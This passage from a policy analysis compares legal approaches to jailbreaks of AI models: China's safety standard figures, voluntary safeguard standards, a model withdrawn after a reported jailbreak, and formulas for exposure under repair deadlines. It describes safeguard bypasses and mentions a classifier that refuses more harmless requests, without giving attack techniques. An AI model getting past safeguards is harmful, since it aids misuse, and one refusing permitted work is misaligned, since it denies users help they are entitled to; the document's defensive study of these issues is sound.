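China's national standard for generative AI is much more specific. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and grew out of the 2024 technical document described earlier. Its main figures are:

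| What the provider needs | Figure | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks | At least 90% | – |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | – |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | – |
| Keywords for filtering | At least 10,000 | Weekly |
| Questions for testing answers | At least 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions for testing refusals | At least 500 that it should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't | Monthly |

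Only the 90 percent figure is in the main requirements. The others are in an appendix of methods "for reference", so they are closer to recommendations. The whole standard is also formally a recommendation, as the GB/T in its number indicates. But it supports the registration process that many public AI services in China have to go through, so a provider that ignored it would be taking a risk.

The main requirements also direct providers to continuously monitor what users type for malicious inputs, promptly handle the safety problems they find, and retrain the model to correct them. Providers must reassess safety after important updates. If someone keeps entering illegal content, the provider must take measures such as suspending the service. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) reports on a separate guide from September 2025 that covers how to grade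 and respond to security incidents.

The numerical tests are a much weaker check on jailbreaks than they look. Each provider writes its own test questions, and the standard specifies their number, languages and topics but not whether any should use disguises such as role-play or codes. The standard also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model, then retesting it, so a high score may reveal little about how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

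The samples are also small. A tester draws at least 300 of the questions that the model should refuse, and the model passes if it refuses 285 of 300. A model that refuses only 93 percent of such questions would still pass about one time in ten by chance.

The topics also differ from the ones most AI safety researchers worry about. The first group of risks includes subversion of the state, separatism and obscenity. No item specifically mentions hacking or biological weapons, although items on terrorism and illegal content could cover them. The 90 percent target applies to the model's unfiltered output, so users of the finished service may see fewer bad answers.

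There is little public evidence on how well Chinese services resist jailbreaks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. But CAISI ran the tests before the standard took effect, on downloaded copies of the model that lacked the filters on DeepSeek's own service. The result is therefore better evidence of the risks of open-weight models than of how well the standard works.

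Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models. Some of these companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Sangfor, helped write the standard. Sangfor, at least, should find weekly keyword updates easy, because its own system can update a guardrail quickly.

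### Standards for testing safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a voluntary attempt to define a result every leading model should reach. Under the standard, developers should have safeguards good enough that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks" reliably gets operational help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. "These jailbreaks" are the publicly available types on FAR.AI's list and their combinations.

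Timm and colleagues concede that it's hard to define how strong a safeguard must be overall, because that depends on who might attack and what they could do. They argue that a minimum is easier to set, since several developers already use defences against these attacks and have described them publicly, so others can copy them. The recommended defences include separate filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals.

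Developers can hardly call a minimum standard based on existing practice impossible to meet, even though two of the four companies in FAR.AI's July 2026 test fell short of it. But such a standard gets stricter only when some developers improve. If attackers found a method that no company could stop, every company might still pass. Version 1.0 also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which FAR.AI has deferred to later versions.

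The UK's AI Security Institute standardises how developers argue that their safeguards are sufficient, but lets them set the threshold they must meet. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why this is sufficient. The reassessment plan matters most for changing attacks, because a developer can commit in advance to new tests at set intervals or whenever someone publishes a new attack technique.

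Neither document has become a common standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. It adds that developers and regulators have no agreed way to decide how much stronger safeguards should become as models grow more capable.

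### Who can revise the rules

The people who can change a requirement are often not the people who have to meet it:

| Text | Legal form | Who can revise it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly management-based, binding | EU legislators, and the Commission for some technical details | No schedule for Articles 15 and 55 |
| EU code of practice | Management-based, voluntary | The AI Office organises revisions | No interval in the Act |
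| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Management-based, binding | State legislators for the law, developers for their plans | Developers review plans at least yearly |
| China's 2025 standard | Performance-based and prescriptive, recommended | National standards bodies for the text, providers for keywords and questions | Weekly or monthly for keywords and questions |
| White House accord | Management-based, voluntary | The companies and the government | Regular meetings |
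| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Performance-based, voluntary | FAR.AI | Periodically |
| UK principles | Guidance on evidence, voluntary | The AI Security Institute | No schedule |

None of these laws and standards is updated continuously like CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. China's keyword lists can change every week, but each provider keeps its own list, so a company that learns of a new attack doesn't have to tell other providers about it.

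The EU's technical standards may come closest once they are ready. If a developer follows one of them, its product is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. But the presumption applies only to an edition that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, so if the standards bodies publish a better edition, following it doesn't earn the presumption until the Commission lists it too.

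Unlike the 2024 technical document, China's 2025 standard cites its glossary of security terms without a date, so it follows the newest edition. This matters little for a glossary, but it would matter a great deal if a standard cited a list of attacks the same way.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the state's AI law covers. The legislature still has to pass any change.

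### A model withdrawn because of a jailbreak

The fastest legal response to a jailbreak so far came from outside AI law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

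The order came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds in the government's letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

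The department sent an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law had not previously controlled access to a running AI model. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

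The two sides also disagreed about the jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over such jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

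Anthropic later tested eight other models, including older and weaker ones, and reported that all could produce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. This supports the company's view that the jailbreak added little danger, though Anthropic stood to benefit from this result.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day, 19 days after the order. CAISI had already reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

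With the model offline, nobody could use the jailbreak, so its exposure share during those 19 days was zero. But legitimate users, including people fixing software flaws, also lost the model. The order came without any published rule about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline, so other developers couldn't know whether a similar finding would lead to the same order for their own models. That uncertainty might discourage a company from inviting outside researchers to look for jailbreaks.

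Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The details of the scheme were still secret on 9 September, when a coalition letter from ARI (2026) asked the president to publish them.

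Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It hasn't set a deadline for the rest.

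## Which form of legal requirement does the evidence favour?

Neither the main AI laws nor Anthropic's proposed scale sets a deadline for fixing most jailbreaks. A legislature that wanted one would have to decide how much detail to put in the statute and how much to leave to developers, regulators or a technical body.

### When does it pay to be specific?

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when lawmakers should settle the content of a law in advance. His shorter *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses water pollution as an example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while what Kaplow calls a standard bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide afterwards which ones count. "Open-ended duty" is a clearer name for it here, because "standard" can also mean a performance-based or technical standard.

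A rule that lists the substances it covers costs more to write than an open-ended duty, because someone has to study the substances first. It then saves money each time someone uses it, since companies can read the list instead of hiring experts and courts don't have to repeat the study. More people also comply, because they can easily find out what the law requires. Rules therefore suit common activities, but an open-ended duty is better for a rare activity because a rule would be used too seldom to recover the extra cost of writing it.

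Suppose a detailed test of jailbreak resistance costs $2 million to write and saves $50,000 each time someone has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. It pays for itself after 40 decisions, which takes six months at 80 decisions a year. If new attacks make the test useless after three months, it will have saved only $1 million. But if a $200,000 update every three months keeps it useful, it recovers its original cost within nine months.

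Kaplow likewise argues that the prospect of change makes a rule less valuable but not worthless, and points out that agencies often revise detailed rules. An open-ended duty doesn't avoid the problem, because companies have to predict how a court's view will change. Rapid change is therefore a reason to make rules easy to revise, but only sometimes a reason to use open-ended duties instead.

Kaplow notes that when people want to evade the law, as in tax evasion, details given in advance can help them do so. Nvidia's chips for China are a lawful example of the same problem.

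Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which favours an open-ended duty. But these companies all repeatedly face the same well-known jailbreaks, and that favours a rule for those attacks.

### Naming the measure

A prescriptive requirement gives developers certainty and is cheap to enforce. It also has democratic authority, because elected legislators chose it and voters can hold them responsible. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* criticises developers' voluntary safety commitments partly because they lack this authority, since private firms decide how much safety is enough. The commitments also don't bind every company or carry penalties.

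Such a requirement would help most with developers who skip known defences. Two of the four companies in FAR.AI's July 2026 test were vulnerable to attacks that the other two resisted. A duty to screen inputs and outputs wouldn't stop AISI's experts, but it might make a $58 search for a jailbreak much more expensive.

The main objection is that a required measure can stay in force long after it stops being useful, as password rules did for 13 years. A developer could also install a weak filter and still comply. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed legal limits, which they call "guardrails", can backfire. If a law bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by postcode, and the ban may prevent developers from finding and correcting this.

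It is therefore safer for the law to make a named measure a minimum requirement than the only requirement. The law should describe what the measure does without specifying the technique.

### Requiring a result

A performance-based standard lets developers replace a technique as soon as they find a better one. It is also closer to the public's concern, which is whether a model helps criminals rather than which filter it uses. Schuett and colleagues recommend this approach for misuse, with standards bodies setting objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and developers choosing the practices.

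The result is only as good as the test, as Volkswagen showed. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, points out that any test covers a finite number of situations and that developers can fit a model too closely to it. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow tasks, such as braking a car, but think they are harder to apply to general models with countless uses. A jailbreak test doesn't have to cover all those uses, because it can ask a fairly narrow question, such as whether a model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent. The harder problem, which braking tests don't face, is that attackers look for conditions the test left out.

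Someone also has to choose the pass mark, and zero failures is unrealistic. Even a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time would make about 100 mistakes in 10 million requests. Yoo favours comparing a system's risks with what would happen without it. For misuse, that would mean asking how much a jailbroken model adds to what an attacker could already get from search engines and other models.

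Skilled evaluators are scarce, and much of the expertise is inside AI companies. AISI has shown that a government can build a team able to get past the safeguards on leading models, but one team can't retest every model after every update.

### Requiring a process

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based requirements, which they compare to a leash that lets the developer explore while someone keeps hold of it. They argue that regulators can't prescribe the right safeguards in advance because AI is too varied and changes too quickly, and because regulators know less than developers do. A duty to keep looking for weaknesses and correcting them also covers new attacks without a change in the law.

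However, a process can be documented but do little in practice. Under California's SB 53, a developer can lengthen its own repair deadline and still comply. Judging whether a process is good also takes more work than checking for a filter, so an understaffed regulator may do little more than read reports.

Schuett and colleagues try to address this by changing the form of the law over time. The law would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would supervise developers closely, perhaps by placing staff permanently in developers' offices, and would quickly build expertise. As good practices emerged, more specific rules would gradually replace the principles.

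The proposal assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a practice more easily than they can prescribe one. Schuett and colleagues say that rules might be better once adequate measures exist and policymakers can describe them. These conditions now seem at least partly met for well-known jailbreaks, but they aren't met for attacks that adapt to the model's replies. By the same reasoning, a law could already set a specific minimum for the known attacks and leave the rest to principles.

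### Revising the requirement continuously

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, thinks the law itself must change much faster. He scored eight EU digital laws, adopted between 2022 and 2024, on 14 criteria for how well they can adapt. Only the European Commission can start a revision of any of them. Reviews typically come every three or five years, and six of the laws make them optional with phrases such as "where appropriate".

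Schrepel would keep basic principles and liability in the statute and move technical thresholds into instruments that officials can change faster. Regulators would receive continuous machine-readable data. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could also trigger a review when a metric crossed a set threshold.

Slow reviews matter most when a law fixes technical details. The EU AI Act requires models to be tested with state-of-the-art methods, so it can cover a new test without amendment. Schrepel scored what the laws contain and didn't measure how well they work, so his results don't show that laws with more of these features keep pace better. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is stronger evidence that fast revision is possible.

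Whoever revises the requirements has a lot of power and may be captured by the industry. Yoo prefers voluntary standards set by bodies that include industry and other interested groups. He considers these bodies quicker and more expert than governments. He concedes that they are vulnerable to capture and to races to the bottom, but says the same is true of government rules. He also expects users to choose the standards that work best. That seems less likely for standards on jailbreaks, because the victims of misuse usually aren't the developer's customers, and customers may even prefer a model that refuses less.

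The law also limits how requirements can be updated. The EU's treaties let legislators delegate only "non-essential" parts of a law to the Commission. In the United States, a federal regulation that cites an outside standard covers only the edition the agency approved, so a new edition doesn't bind anyone until the agency adopts it. These limits stop a private committee from rewriting people's legal duties, but they also slow updates.

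### Laws with automatic triggers

Legislators can also write future changes into a law. Skladany proposes laws that branch like a decision tree, so that one set of taxes and benefits takes effect if AI destroys jobs and another if it creates them. For AI models, he mostly suggests triggers and sliding scales that tighten the rules as models become more capable. Legislators could act without knowing how AI will develop, and companies would know what to expect.

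But a trigger is itself a static rule and can go out of date. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. O'Keefe and Frazier note in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that reasoning models have complicated the relationship between training computation and capability. A trigger based on an event, such as a confirmed universal jailbreak, should last longer because nobody has to predict which technique will cause the event.

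O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, propose a trigger based on the cost of compliance. Legislators could pass a law now that takes effect only when compliance becomes cheap. They expect AI to lower the cost by doing much of the work that regulation creates, such as testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports.

Their sample law would restrict the export of models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated system that could identify such models for at most $10,000 per evaluation, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent.

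O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several limits. AI can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law or replace tests that require people. Someone could also use the evaluation system to train a more dangerous model. And dangerous capabilities might arrive before the compliance tools, in which case the law would take effect too late.

For jailbreaks, the prospect of easier compliance is a weak reason to wait, because AI makes attacks easier too. Suppose AI halves both the developer's repair time, from 14 days to 7, and the time until the next bypass, from 30 days to 15. The system is still exposed 31.8 percent of the time. Automation reduces that share only if it speeds up defenders more than attackers.

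### One duty in three drafts

Suppose a legislature wants to limit how long universal jailbreaks work. It can compare drafts of the law using the same formula, r/(a + r), where r is the average repair time and a is the average time from a fix to the next bypass. It considers a list of blocked patterns that it revises every three years, a three-day repair deadline, and a floor, which is a minimum level of resistance each model must show in a test. The last row combines the deadline with the floor.

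| Draft | a | r | Exposure share | Share if each bypass goes unnoticed for 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List revised every three years | 30 days | 1,095 days | 97.3% | About the same |
| Repair within 3 days | 30 days | 3 days | 9.1% | 43.4% |
| Tested floor, with 14-day repairs | 120 days | 14 days | 10.4% | 22.1% |
| Deadline and floor together | 120 days | 3 days | 2.4% | 16.1% |

The list does so badly because the developer in the example blocks only what the law names. If the law let developers add their own defences, and they did, r would be their own repair time and the old list would do little harm. The 97.3 percent figure therefore applies when the law prevents developers from improving their defences, or when a developer does only what the law requires.

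The deadline and the floor perform almost equally only if developers notice each bypass immediately. The last column assumes that the repair period starts when the developer learns of the bypass. With these numbers, the floor does better once bypasses go unnoticed for more than 16 hours on average. A deadline also depends on developers meeting it, and US agencies met CISA's one-week limit for critical flaws only about half the time. If half of the repairs took 3 days and the other half took 30, the exposure share would be 35.5 percent.

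The estimate for the floor assumes that better safeguards make each bypass take four times as long to find. No study has measured this effect for a legal requirement. If the floor only doubled the time, from 30 to 60 days, the model would be exposed 18.9 percent of the time. Against an expert who found a new jailbreak one day after every fix, even three-day repairs would leave the model exposed 75 percent of the time.

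### Dividing the work

The evidence best supports a statute that sets the duty, the repair deadline and the power to inspect, combined with a technical body that revises the tests. These parts have worked separately in the EPA's emissions tests and CISA's catalogue. Nobody has yet tried the combination on AI safeguards, and it could fail in several ways.

A time limit that starts when a developer learns of a jailbreak gives developers a reason not to look for one. Inspectors would therefore need to attack the deployed version without warning, and outside researchers would need a way to report jailbreaks to the regulator, whose receipt of a report would start the time limit. Schuett and colleagues recommend that companies, at a minimum, accept such reports, respond promptly where they can and promise not to retaliate against the researchers.

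A deadline in a statute is also hard to correct. Three days may be too long for a jailbreak that helps someone hack a hospital today, and too short to test a complicated fix safely. A better statute would set a maximum and let the technical body shorten it for severe cases. Developers could meet the deadline with a temporary measure, such as switching off one feature, while they prepare a full fix. The tests would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, or developers could meet every deadline by blocking too much.

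The technical body may be the weakest part. If the leading developers dominate it, they could set the minimum standard low enough to suit themselves, or high enough to keep out smaller rivals. If it loses its funding, the tests stop changing and the law relies on a static rule again. The power to inspect offers some protection against both problems if inspectors can use attacks that aren't in the official tests.

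If the body publishes every test prompt, developers can train on them, and Yoo warns that disclosing defences can show attackers what to target. But companies can't prepare for a completely secret test, or easily challenge an unfair result. The body could publish the types of attack and the pass mark, keep the exact prompts secret, and show a developer only the prompts its model failed.

Finally, a repair deadline has no effect on copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and a test before release offers little protection if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. If a model has a dangerous capability, the only effective legal control may be to stop the developer from releasing its weights.
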